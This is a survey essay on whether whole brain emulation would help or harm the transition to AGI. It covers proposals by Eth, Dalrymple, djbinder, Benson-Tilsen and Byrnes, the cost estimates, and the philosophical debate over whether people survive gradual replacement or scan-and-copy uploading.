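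### The case for nanoscale neural probes

The physicist Daniel Eth took up Salamon's open question of how to speed up emulation more than dangerous related technologies. His paper *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compared emulation with two kinds of purpose-built AI. Programmers might design one kind from the ground up. The other, neuromorphic AI, would borrow key features of the brain without copying any particular person's.

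Eth responded to an argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that if emulation comes first, there are two risky transitions instead of one, because designed AI will eventually be the most powerful kind and humanity has to survive its arrival in any case. He argued that the first transition would be fairly mild. The world already contains seven billion minds of human intelligence, and none has taken over. A brain's messy structure would slow down attempts to improve it, and psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. The second transition would then be safer because emulations could work on it at high speed. They could also give feedback to an AI that was learning human values much faster than biological humans could.

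Eth expected the first uploads to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate whom to scan and most people would rather upload someone better than themselves. He conceded that this might not hold in Hanson's scenario, where the market selects for profitable workers and competing firms may treat safeguards as dispensable. So the project needs to upload people chosen for their character, and put them to work on AI, before firms start uploading whoever would earn the most.

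He summed up the comparison as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first, because an AI that is a little like a brain is messier and harder to give chosen values. It then rises steeply towards a full emulation, which already has human values. He drew the curve from his own judgement, without data. If he is right about its shape, stopping halfway to emulation would be less safe than never starting.

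Eth therefore singled out nanoscale neural probes, which nobody has yet built, but which would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He pointed out that neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies, and communicate with around 200 less common signalling chemicals besides the ten or so common ones. Microscopes that destroy the tissue can show its structure but not this activity. Eth considered probes practically essential for emulation, but thought developers of neuromorphic AI could work from general principles and fill the gaps with their own algorithms. Faster progress on probes should therefore help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Because few people worked on probes, each extra researcher would also make more difference.

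Probes would also help neuromorphic AI, and might bring it ahead of designed AI. Eth answered that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together because they share so much technology, so a small speedup is more likely to reverse their order than to put either ahead of designed AI. Suppose, with dates invented for the example, that neuromorphic AI would arrive in 30 years, emulation in 32 and designed AI in 50. If probes bring emulation forward by three years without changing the other dates, emulation comes first. But if designed AI would arrive in 10 years, it still comes first by a wide margin, so Eth's argument is useful only if designed AI is slow to arrive.

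Unusually, his proposal doesn't require anyone to choose an upload route. Recordings from living brains would improve the functional model that scan-and-copy needs and bring engineers closer to the devices that nanotransfer requires.

### Davidad's plan for uploads before 2040

By 2023, many people in the field expected AGI much sooner than before, so participants at a workshop near Oxford that May reconsidered emulation. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy would work only if AGI was not extremely close, if a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and if the effort did not create other risks or ethical problems.

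One speaker was the Oxford researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who proposed a plan for human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He explained it further that autumn in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue with Anders Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, who posts as jacobjacob. The plan is a form of scan-and-copy:

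1. Researchers record and disturb the activity of living human tissue, using slices of brain and organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory.
2. They cut up the same tissue, swell it so that ordinary light can show finer detail, and attach fluorescent labels to the receptors at its synapses.
3. An AI system learns to predict the recorded activity from these still images.
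4. Machines slice a whole preserved brain and share the samples among a very large number of microscopes working in parallel.
5. The AI fills in the emulation's parameters from the images, and engineers spread the resulting network across many computers.

Dalrymple thought the second step was the most likely to fail. He reasoned that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far, so fast thinking must depend on electrical signals in cell membranes and on diffusion across the tiny gaps at synapses. A scan would have to record the proteins embedded in the membranes as well as the membranes' shapes, because the proteins determine how each patch responds. He guessed that dozens of different kinds matter, and the scan would have to measure how densely each is packed all over every neuron. Fluorescent labels come in too few distinguishable colours to mark them all at once. Researchers could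 wash out each set of labels and add another, many times over, without damaging the sample, or they could join several colours into a barcode on a single molecule, though he was unsure of the chemistry. He put the chance that membrane proteins would block the project at about 70%.

The scan would also be enormous. A human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and the method swells tissue elevenfold in each direction. Dalrymple worked through the cost for a ten-year scan:

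1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³

1.9 m³ ÷ 10^-14 m³ per second ≈ 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds

1.9 × 10^14 s ÷ 3 × 10^8 s ≈ 600,000 microscopes

600,000 × $200,000 = $120 billion

This leaves out research and running costs. Imaging with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, might cost about $3 billion, but it can distinguish very few labels. It would be enough only if researchers could infer which proteins a cell contains from the cell's shape and the size of its synapses. To find out whether they can, they would first have to solve the labelling problem on samples from every region of the brain.

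Another participant worried more about the loop between experiment and model. If a simulation doesn't match the tissue, the fault could be in the software, the scan, the recording or some process nobody has thought of, and researchers could spend years adjusting parameters without learning which. Dalrymple suggested practising on organoids, which are small enough to record completely and then slice, and added that nobody was really trying to upload one.

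### Emulations that cannot learn

Dalrymple said in the comments that any process he knew of would probably produce frozen emulations. Jacobjacob suggested a test in which a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad is uploaded with fixed synapses just before the exam. Jacobjacob's intuition was that the upload would do about as well as the original. A commenter replied that the medallist had done most of her figuring out during months of study beforehand. An emulation of a great physicist that could not build new knowledge on old would know a lot of string theory but wouldn't write the next important paper.

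Some safety work may require only short tasks. Dalrymple mentioned factored cognition, the idea that many workers can solve a hard problem if each handles a small piece and passes on written results. This would fit well with Shulman's practice of starting a fresh copy for every task, but Dalrymple was unsure whether it works. If it doesn't, Salamon's 4,000 years would amount to the same person's first day of work repeated more than a million times. Even if uploads could learn fully, Dalrymple did not think uploading would save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing it.

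### Too few volunteers, and advice nobody has to take

A critic in the same comments expected few people to volunteer for a procedure that destroys the brain and might produce a damaged copy. Those who did would probably be "deeply atypical" and might include dangerous fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts and mountaineers, and one said they would probably volunteer if dying of cancer. The critic answered that astronauts expect to come home, and that the project could use only people who could contribute to the research.

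An unusual pool of volunteers harms a safety project much more than it harms Hanson's firm. The firm needs one willing person who is good at her job, while the project needs someone it would trust in thousands of copies with power over the development of AI. Nondestructive scanning would widen the pool if it ever worked. Gradual replacement might too, but only to include people willing to be copied at the end of the process.

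The critic's other objection was political: the world already has a completely effective safety strategy, which is not to build strong AGI, but won't adopt it universally. The critic saw no reason to expect the world to adopt whatever a group of uploads recommends instead. Another commenter guessed that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible but wrong solution, and that everyone would die when somebody used it.

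Salamon's arms-race example partly avoids the political objection. In it, the leading developer itself builds the AI, so rivals don't have to agree to anything, though they do have to stay behind for four years. But the developer would then be making an irreversible decision for everyone else, on the advice of people it had chosen and copied and could restart at will.

### Would an emulated person be a trustworthy worker?

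*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the forum memo that also describes the frozen emulation, makes the fullest case against the platform argument. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, an automated news summary, lists the memo's author by the username djbinder. The author worked with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and says that the ideas are the author's own but that the model wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the detailed cost arithmetic.

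The memo expects AGI to arrive first, so an emulated researcher would have to compete with AI as well as with ordinary people. Djbinder's central estimate is that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 for a senior professional. If the emulation ran at no more than about five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the professional. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give the emulation 20 years of working time. For $40,000 an hour, a project could instead hire 200 experts, and unlike emulation, this would not require killing anyone. The emulation would still be better for work that has to be done in sequence or that only one exceptional person can do.

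The next problem is fidelity. Eth argued that brains tolerate small errors. Djbinder accepts this for the moment-to-moment activity of neurons, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. But Djbinder argues that small errors in the rules of learning could leave an upload "effectively drunk or insane". Shulman's remedy of restarting from a saved state would limit slow drift in character, but it would also erase what the emulation had learned. That loss would be acceptable for an inspector who works for an hour but ruinous for a researcher who has to spend decades on a theory.

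The memo questions whether even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than an AI. In djbinder's view, developers can see more of a language model's internal states than an emulation's, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. A person's good record in ordinary life also doesn't show how she would behave as a thousand copies with extraordinary power. Salamon's side can answer that people have much longer experience of judging human character, and that an emulation's owner could also inspect every part of the emulation. Nobody can settle this by experiment yet, because there is no emulation to test. But a human origin alone is a weak guarantee of good behavior, given how badly people with unchecked power have often behaved.

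A bolder plan is to make an emulated person more intelligent in stages until she becomes a superintelligence with human values. Salamon had warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". Djbinder adds that since slight chemical changes can alter a personality, a large increase in intelligence could alter it much more. Checking the result would probably be harder than checking an AI whose structure its developers had chosen. Other developers would have to stop improving their own, better AI systems while the work went on, which djbinder thinks unlikely without a global moratorium. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium, or 1% for both. These are rough guesses, and they apply to a world where AGI comes first. If emulation came first, the leading developer could delay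 AGI on its own for as long as it kept its lead.

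## The view that emulation research does harm before it succeeds

In Eth's J-shaped curve, the least safe AI lies partway between ordinary software and a full emulation. In the forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who posts as TsviBT, argues that most emulation projects would end up there. The essay probably dates from June 2026 or later, since it mentions an investment that the press reported on 4 June 2026. He shares Salamon's hopes for a finished emulation but objects to what researchers would have to discover first.

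### From partial emulation to faster AI

Benson-Tilsen counts as emulation research any work that helps people reproduce, on a computer, the algorithms behind human intelligence. His idea of a partial emulation is just as broad, and includes the tools and knowledge for making one as well as the running model. A partial emulation need not speak or think. A model of a single neuron that stayed accurate for a long time would qualify. His argument runs as follows:

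1. Researchers will learn to reproduce the brain piece by piece, over many years.
2. Long before they can emulate a whole person, they will therefore be able to reproduce some of the mechanisms that make people intelligent.
3. AI developers can take those mechanisms, enlarge or retrain them, and build them into systems that otherwise have little in common with a person.
4. A project that makes real progress is much more likely to stop partway than to finish.
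5. Faster progress in AI, before anyone knows how to make it safe, raises the risk of human extinction.

He concludes that the research is harmful by default. He thinks solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would make things worse, and only solving nearly all of them would make things better.

Progress would be piecemeal because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Some regions are hard to reach, some cell types are rare, and changes that take days are harder to record than changes that take milliseconds. Benson-Tilsen thinks it very unlikely that a team would spend 95% of its time building a scanner and then get all the brain data at once.

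He accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but he thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much worth taking. He sees a parallel in AI safety research, where in his view people who worked openly on how intelligent systems function sped up AI without learning how to make it safe.

A simple inequality shows what the conclusion depends on. Take a project that has made real progress. Let p be its chance of going on to a full emulation, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm from its partial results, which it produces whether or not it finishes. The project is worthwhile only if

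pB > H, or p > H/B

If, for example, a full emulation would do 20 times as much good as the partial results do harm, the project needs a better than 5% chance of finishing to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the harm is tiny can support a project that is very unlikely to finish.

One commenter objected that AI companies are advancing so fast that leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen replied that an emulation could rescue humanity only if it had abilities that AI still lacked, and that its makers would first have to get those abilities into a computer, where other people could take them. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants emulated researchers to outthink AI. It is weaker against people who value emulations mainly for their human motives, because AI developers may have little use for those motives.

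### Secrecy, shortcuts and the frozen emulation

A project could try to keep all its work secret until it had a working emulation. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large, slow project could do this. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. Djbinder's memo estimates that making the microscopes and processing one brain's tissue within a year would take the equivalent of 1,500 to 4,000 full-time workers at the peak. But most of them would know nothing about how neurons learn, so a project might protect its most dangerous results by restricting them to a much smaller team.

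If researchers could scan and simulate every atom in a brain, they could copy it without understanding any of it or extracting an algorithm. Nobody has the scanner or the computers to do this. Practical proposals all simplify something to save effort, and researchers have to test models of small pieces first to find out which simplifications work. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and probably could for some time beforehand.

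Another possibility is a frozen emulation, which doesn't learn. On this view, the dangerous algorithms lie in slow chemical changes, so a frozen emulation would provide the benefits of a human mind without revealing those algorithms. Benson-Tilsen answers that a human mind that stayed plausible for only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model. A frozen emulation might therefore be fairly safe to develop, but it would give a safety project little that it doesn't already have.

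Finally, a team that lacked data on some mechanism could train the emulation until it behaved correctly overall. Benson-Tilsen expects this to make the emulation more capable without making it much more human, because it is easier to find a mechanism that works than the one human brains use. Like any emulation with slightly wrong learning rules, the result might drift from the original person. The main reason to trust an emulation is that it works as a particular person's brain does, and every gap filled this way weakens that reason. The team would also have shown AI developers how to turn brain data into a stronger system.

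The severity of this problem depends on what the team trains on. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to study small animals, learn how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour, and apply the results to larger brains. They cite an experiment in which the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicted its strength. A model fitted to such measurements stays closer to biology than one trained to perform a task. But synapse strength is only one property, and Benson-Tilsen points out that changes over hours and days would be harder to infer from a still image. A team would be most tempted to train for performance when modelling those changes.

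He allows several exceptions to his conclusion:

- A frozen emulation might turn out to be both useful and easy to make.
- AI developers might find partial emulations harder to exploit than he expects.
- Brain mapping on its own might do more good than harm, though he believes this only "a little bit".
- Another group might already have found the brain's dangerous algorithms without yet turning them into AGI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and might be worth racing to finish.

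He adds that he is not an expert in neuroscience, formed these opinions recently, and has not looked hard for a plan that would meet his objections.

### Bostrom's earlier warning

Bostrom raised a similar worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "technology coupling". People who push for emulation might get brain-inspired AI instead, because the two need much of the same knowledge. This builds on an earlier chapter which, according to the online summary *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, describes a range of ways to copy the brain. Developers who copy it very closely get an emulation, while those who borrow only a few key insights may get an AI very unlike a human. A low-fidelity emulation could do some human tasks but be alien in other respects.

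Bostrom left open how closely the two technologies are linked. Eth thought developers could loosen the link by choosing the right tools, such as nanoscale probes. Benson-Tilsen thinks any serious attempt at emulation will produce what AI developers need. He also worries less about which kind of AGI comes first than about how soon any kind arrives.

### Wiring maps and learning rules

Within emulation research, the strongest case for an exception is connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues for it by distinguishing two parts of the brain. He thinks that the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, and that people who understood those algorithms would start building superhuman AGI almost immediately. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits with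 particular jobs, which produce innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind friendship and morality. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, so that anyone who later builds brain-like AI knows how to give it good ones.

Wiring maps would help with that order. In the cortex, a map mostly records what the brain has already learned, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learns. Scientists have also published so much about the cortex that another map would add little. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, researchers need to explain the wiring itself. In a 2026 exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes estimated that scientists carefully describe about ten of the few thousand groups of neurons in these regions each year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries.

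Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for public policy in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They write that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Byrnes played some part in bringing about the proposal, so it is not independent support.

None of this defends emulation as a whole, which needs a functional model as well as a map. Byrnes expects that anyone who understood a brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, and that somebody probably would. In their exchange, he and Benson-Tilsen agreed about this but disagreed about maps. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that a project to emulate a person would map the cortex too. If it published a map of a mouse brain, someone could reconstruct the cortex, make it many times larger and train it. Byrnes thought there was some risk of bringing AGI forward, but that it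 was low enough to accept for what the maps might teach about making AI safe.

They also disagree about how far away AGI is and how much it could be delayed. Benson-Tilsen considers it more likely than not that AGI is over 20 years away, and thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. A leak that shortened such a delay would do serious harm. Byrnes thinks long timelines are less likely than not and considers an effective worldwide halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely, so he puts more weight on preparing for AGI.

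### Emulation without understanding

Some emulation researchers argue that the work need not reveal the brain's algorithms. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, held a workshop on AI safety in March 2019. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that the foundation's founder, Randal Koene, raised the possibility that emulation research would supply the crucial insight for superintelligent AI. Koene and Sandberg discussed this and concluded that the research would not necessarily do so. Wiley relies on the idea behind the 2008 roadmap, that researchers can copy a brain's parts without understanding how it thinks.

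Experience with AI partly supports them. Developers can read every number inside a language model and still understand little of how it works, and an emulated brain might be just as opaque. But developers didn't need to understand neural networks to train larger ones. If a functional model included the rules for how synapses change, an AI company could try those rules in its own systems without knowing why they worked.

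Byrnes doubts that researchers can emulate a brain without understanding it. Nobody can simulate every molecule, so researchers have to decide which details matter, and he thinks they can't do that without some idea of what the brain is computing. He says that even the fastest modern computer could not simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, the 1972 video game, quickly enough to play it. If he is right, researchers will need the knowledge that Koene and Sandberg hoped to do without.

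### The one-day estimate

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts a number on the harm. Djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's contribution to AI progress by the investment's share of the relevant neuroscience. Let T be the number of years until AGI, F the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I the investment, and S the yearly spending on neuroscience that bears on computation. Then

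acceleration = T × F × I / (S × T) = F × I / S

T cancels out. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has more AI progress to contribute to, but the investment makes up a smaller part of the total spending. The central estimate uses 3% for F and 7% for I/S:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years ≈ 0.8 days

Djbinder's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% comes partly from a list of major advances in deep learning, sorted by how much neuroscience contributed to each. Counted generously, neuroscience gets about 20% of the credit over the whole history of the field, 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. Some well-known examples of its influence are doubtful. Computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from delayed rewards, nearly a decade before a 1997 study found a similar pattern in dopamine neurons. Djbinder also argues that if neuroscience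 contributed much more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be making a large mistake by not funding it, since AI research and development gets $100–200 billion a year and the relevant neuroscience $2–4 billion.

Ideas and tools also move from AI to brain research. Jain and Lichtman (2026) review two decades of brain mapping and argue that AI will drive much of the field's further progress. This fits djbinder's history but makes that history a weaker guide to the future, since AI may soon give researchers far better brain data and models than they have had.

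The estimate changes as follows under other assumptions. The 50-fold multiplier in the last row is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Acceleration from $100 million |
|---|---|
| Djbinder's central estimate | 0.8 days |
| Relevant neuroscience gets only $0.5 billion a year | 2.2 days |
| Each decade, neuroscience has a 20% chance of a breakthrough that saves five years | 2.6 days |
| Both of these changes | 7.3 days |
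| Central estimate, but emulation research helps AI 50 times as much per dollar as average neuroscience | 38 days |

The $0.5 billion is djbinder's own figure for all basic neuroscience, from the memo's main text. The appendix uses $1–2 billion for only the part that bears on computation. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and djbinder describes the appendices as less polished than the rest. The inconsistency makes little difference, because the answer is a matter of days with either figure.

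A more serious weakness is the assumption that a dollar of emulation research helps AI about as much as an average dollar of neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen's central claim is that emulation researchers would be looking for the mechanisms AI lacks. The past record can't refute him, because he expects dangerous results only once researchers get much closer to an emulation. Still, to bring AGI forward by a year, $100 million of emulation research would have to be about 480 times as useful to AI per dollar as average neuroscience.

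Schons and Djbinder also have different amounts of money in mind. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, so $100 million would pay for only a small part of one. If the effect scales in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 77 days, though the formula becomes unreliable once a single programme is larger than the rest of the field. A small grant could therefore be nearly harmless even if a programme big enough to succeed would be dangerous. Djbinder doesn't recommend the small grant either, because it would do so little to speed up emulation.

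### Flourish as evidence

Benson-Tilsen's main example of people who would exploit brain research is Flourish, an AI start-up. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Alphabet's venture arm GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio. Flourish wants to develop brain-inspired AI that needs much less power than large language models, and says that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information.

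Benson-Tilsen emphasises a more alarming aim than saving energy. He quotes a neuroscientist at the company who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. The two aims are compatible, since a more efficient learning algorithm could also save power.

The investment shows that people will spend a lot to look for brain algorithms, but not that they will find any. It also counts against djbinder's comparison of budgets, which assumes that AI investors would already be funding neuroscience if it had much to offer. One company has now raised between a quarter and a half of what djbinder thinks the world spends each year on the relevant research. But a separate emulation project makes less difference as more money goes directly into finding these algorithms. Benson-Tilsen replies that an unusually determined emulation team could still find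 something the others had missed.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The strongest evidence against djbinder's 3% would be a brain-derived component that improves AI. Suppose a company's system uses a learning rule taken from brain data and learns more than a conventional system from the same data and computing power. If the advantage disappears when engineers remove the rule, the 3% would look much too low. Lower power consumption alone would be weaker evidence, because it could come from better chips.

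If researchers publish a complete mouse connectome and AI companies gain nothing from it over several years, that would support Byrnes's view that maps are fairly safe. Koene and Sandberg's view would be supported if researchers emulated an animal that learned as the living one did, without having worked out its learning algorithm, and nobody could use its rules to improve an AI. If AI companies began recruiting emulation researchers or paying for their data, that might be an earlier sign that the research helps AI development.

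Benson-Tilsen wants to hold the research back without waiting for proof that he is right, because the proof would come only after the damage was done. He compares funders to people at a used-car lot who know that some of the cars are good but can't tell which. Byrnes agrees that researchers should be very reluctant to risk bringing AGI forward, but he thinks funders still have to judge each proposal on its merits.

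### How the worry applies to each route

Scan-and-copy lets researchers separate the scan from the functional model. They could map brains for years, which Byrnes considers relatively safe, without studying how neurons learn. The risk would rise once the maps were finished and only the learning rules were missing, because training for performance might then be the quickest way to get something running. The maps would also be files that anyone with access could copy.

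Gradual replacement needs a good functional model much earlier. A device that permanently replaces even one neuron in a living person has to reproduce how the cell responds and how it changes over months and years. The model this requires is very close to Benson-Tilsen's example of a dangerous partial emulation, the long-term model of a single neuron. Such devices would probably reach patients as medical implants long before anyone replaced a whole brain, so their workings would be hard to keep secret. A device might learn to imitate its neuron without storing a rule people could read, but its designers would still know how to build something that learns as neurons do.

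Gradual replacement might produce a more faithfully human upload than scan-and-copy. Each device can learn from the cell it is about to replace, so engineers have less need to invent missing mechanisms, and doctors could stop if the patient began to change. But by the time the upload was finished, AI developers would have had its most useful parts for longer than with scan-and-copy.

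## The view that the route decides whether the person survives

Many people who discuss uploading believe that a person would survive gradual replacement, but that scan-and-copy would kill her and create somebody else with her memories. If they are right, the choice of route decides whether each person who uploads lives or dies, regardless of how it affects wages or the arrival of AI.

According to Mind Matters (2025), the futurist Ray Kurzweil suggests in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that a copy of you probably isn't you, but that replacing your neurons gradually would preserve you. Mind Matters objects that both procedures keep the brain's pattern intact, so if only one of them preserves the person, a person can't simply be a pattern. Anyone who prefers gradual replacement on these grounds has to name something besides the pattern that survival requires.

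### What each route interrupts

*The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) lists four breaks in scan-and-copy that worry people. The upload starts in a new place, it is made entirely of new matter, some time passes before it runs, and the brain's activity stops completely in between. Other procedures, real or imagined, involve only some of these breaks.

| Procedure | Jump to a new place | All new matter at once | Gap in time | Brain activity stops |
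|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-and-copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviving a frozen brain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instant teleportation with new matter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradual replacement, as usually described | No | No | No | No |

Theories of personal identity differ on which breaks in continuity a person can survive. Chalmers describes biological theories, on which a person survives as long as her brain or body does, and psychological theories, on which she survives as long as her memories and other mental states continue in the right way. In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman used, 67% of those who favoured a psychological theory thought a person would survive teleportation, and 22% thought she would die. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% thought she would survive and 70% thought she would die.

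The most common worry is that scan-and-copy breaks the stream of consciousness. Sleep and anaesthesia break it too, and nobody supposes that a new person wakes up. Wiley adds that some patients recover from conditions that should have ended any such stream, and that everyone treats them as the same people. This is good evidence that survival doesn't require unbroken experience. But those patients wake up with their own brains, so we can infer little from their cases about people who receive new ones.

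### Chalmers's argument from gradual to sudden uploading

Chalmers begins with consciousness, because a person who became a machine that felt nothing would not have survived in any way that matters. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain bit by bit with circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. The patient behaves as before and says she is still conscious. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished, replacing one tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would stay.

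He then asks whether the patient, now called Dave, is the same person at the end. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If Dave is the same person after each month as he was the month before, then he is still the original Dave after 100 months. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the replacements killed him or that he died gradually. Either answer is uncomfortable, because the matter in everybody's brain changes over the years.

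The next step is to speed the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, or minutes, or seconds. The limit is a replacement that happens all at once:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. Therefore Dave survives instant uploading.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best option is to reject the second premise. Gradual replacement, unlike instant replacement, produces a series of part-biological, part-artificial Daves, and perhaps each passes his identity on to the next.

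Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, the biological man seems to be Dave, and so to keep Dave's house and friends, while the emulation seems to be someone else. Destroying the brain wouldn't seem to change who the emulation is, so Dave wouldn't survive a destructive scan either. Chalmers thinks the best answer is that Dave divides. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, and some hold that the patient survives as both people.

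He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading. He instinctively leans towards thinking they would survive destructive uploading too, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He doesn't give odds for either.

### Wiley and Koene's argument that the routes are equivalent

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently accept one route and reject the other. They dispute the claim that even a perfect scan-and-copy would create someone else, so they assume that both procedures work perfectly. They also assume that both produce physical networks of artificial neurons that are identical down to the last atom. They compare each route with an imaginary third procedure, in which a device sits beside every neuron and learns its behaviour. When someone throws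 a master switch, all the devices take over at once.

The first comparison is between this instant replacement and scan-and-copy, which differ in how far they move each neuron's function. Wiley and Koene point out that instant replacement also involves movement, because a device can't occupy the same space as its neuron. Each neuron's function jumps by roughly 10 to 100 microns, which adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres over 86 billion neurons. Someone who thinks that a copy across the room is a different person must therefore either say how far is too far or accept that identity fades with distance, so that one of two identical brains might hold 80% of the original person and the other 30%.

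The total distance is less impressive than it sounds, since no function moves more than a tenth of a millimetre and the whole brain stays in the skull. But the problem of where to draw the line remains even without the argument from distance, and most people who reject scan-and-copy would probably agree that distance itself doesn't kill the person.

The second comparison, between instant and gradual replacement, keeps the place the same and varies the speed. To finish in 100 days, the devices would need to replace about 10,000 neurons every second; to finish in one day, about a million. Again, Wiley and Koene see no sensible speed at which to put a cut-off, and no sensible way for identity to fade as the speed increases. Examining the finished brain could not reveal how quickly the devices took over. Wiley and Koene therefore think it simpler to assume that speed has no effect on identity.

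If scan-and-copy is equivalent to instant replacement, and instant replacement to gradual replacement, then scan-and-copy is equivalent to gradual replacement. This implies only that people survive both or neither. Wiley and Koene prefer the conclusion that people survive both, and compare a person to a book or a song, which remains the same work however many copies exist.

The comparison of distances is newer, since Chalmers and others had already discussed speed. But the argument depends more on the comparison of speeds, which assumes that a brain's history can affect whose brain it is only if that history leaves a physical trace. That assumption is open to doubt. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, even though no examination of the twin would show that he was not Chalmers.

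The assumption of identical products also limits what the argument shows about real projects. A firm that wanted cheap copies would run them as software on ordinary computers rather than build a network of artificial neurons for each. Wiley and Koene believe software would be good enough, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Weber's defence of selective optimism

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber argues that people can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. He accepts the comparison of distances for the sake of argument but disputes the comparison of speeds, arguing that speed can affect whether a thing survives, as it does with cars. A mechanic who replaces a few worn parts returns the same car, but one who throws away every part and assembles the same model from new ones returns a different car.

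His explanation is that a lasting thing causes its own later states from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. A car, for example, is red today because it was red yesterday. If someone gathered all the matter from a Michelangelo statue that had crumbled centuries ago and arranged it exactly as before, the result would be a replica, because the old statue would not have caused the new one to exist in the right way. Speed matters only because it affects how much of this causation remains.

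Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an established part of the whole. In general, suppose someone replaces r parts per unit of time out of N, and each new part takes k units to become established. Once the process is under way, the share of the object's next state that comes from established parts is

1 − rk/N

With N = 100 and k = 3, this is 0.97 if one part changes per unit of time, 0.85 if five do and 0.70 if ten do. In instant replacement it is zero, because the new parts cause the object's entire next state but have not yet done anything in the object.

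If the full procedure takes a time T, then r is N/T, and the formula becomes 1 − k/T. The number of neurons cancels out, so the share depends only on how long a device takes to become part of the brain compared with how long the whole operation takes. If a device needed one day, the share would be 99% for an operation lasting 100 days and 50% for one lasting two days. Weber says that devices become established by taking part in the brain's work, but he doesn't say how long this takes, and it is hard to see how anybody could measure it. Wiley and Koene could fairly object that this is the sort of undetectable property they wanted to avoid.

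Weber's positive argument applies this to people. In gradual replacement, a single piece of mental hardware slowly turns from a biological brain into an artificial one, whereas in scan-and-copy one piece of hardware ends and another begins. Weber relies on what he considers the standard theory of personal identity, on which a person survives only if her mental life continues to depend on the same hardware. On that theory, she survives gradual replacement and dies in scan-and-copy. Some biological theories imply the same, but because gradual replacement leaves the rest of the body alive.

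Some people hold a broader psychological theory than the standard one, on which any reliable causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough for the person to survive. A scan supplies such a link, because what was in the brain causes the upload's memories. People who hold this theory can agree with Weber about cars and still expect to survive scan-and-copy.

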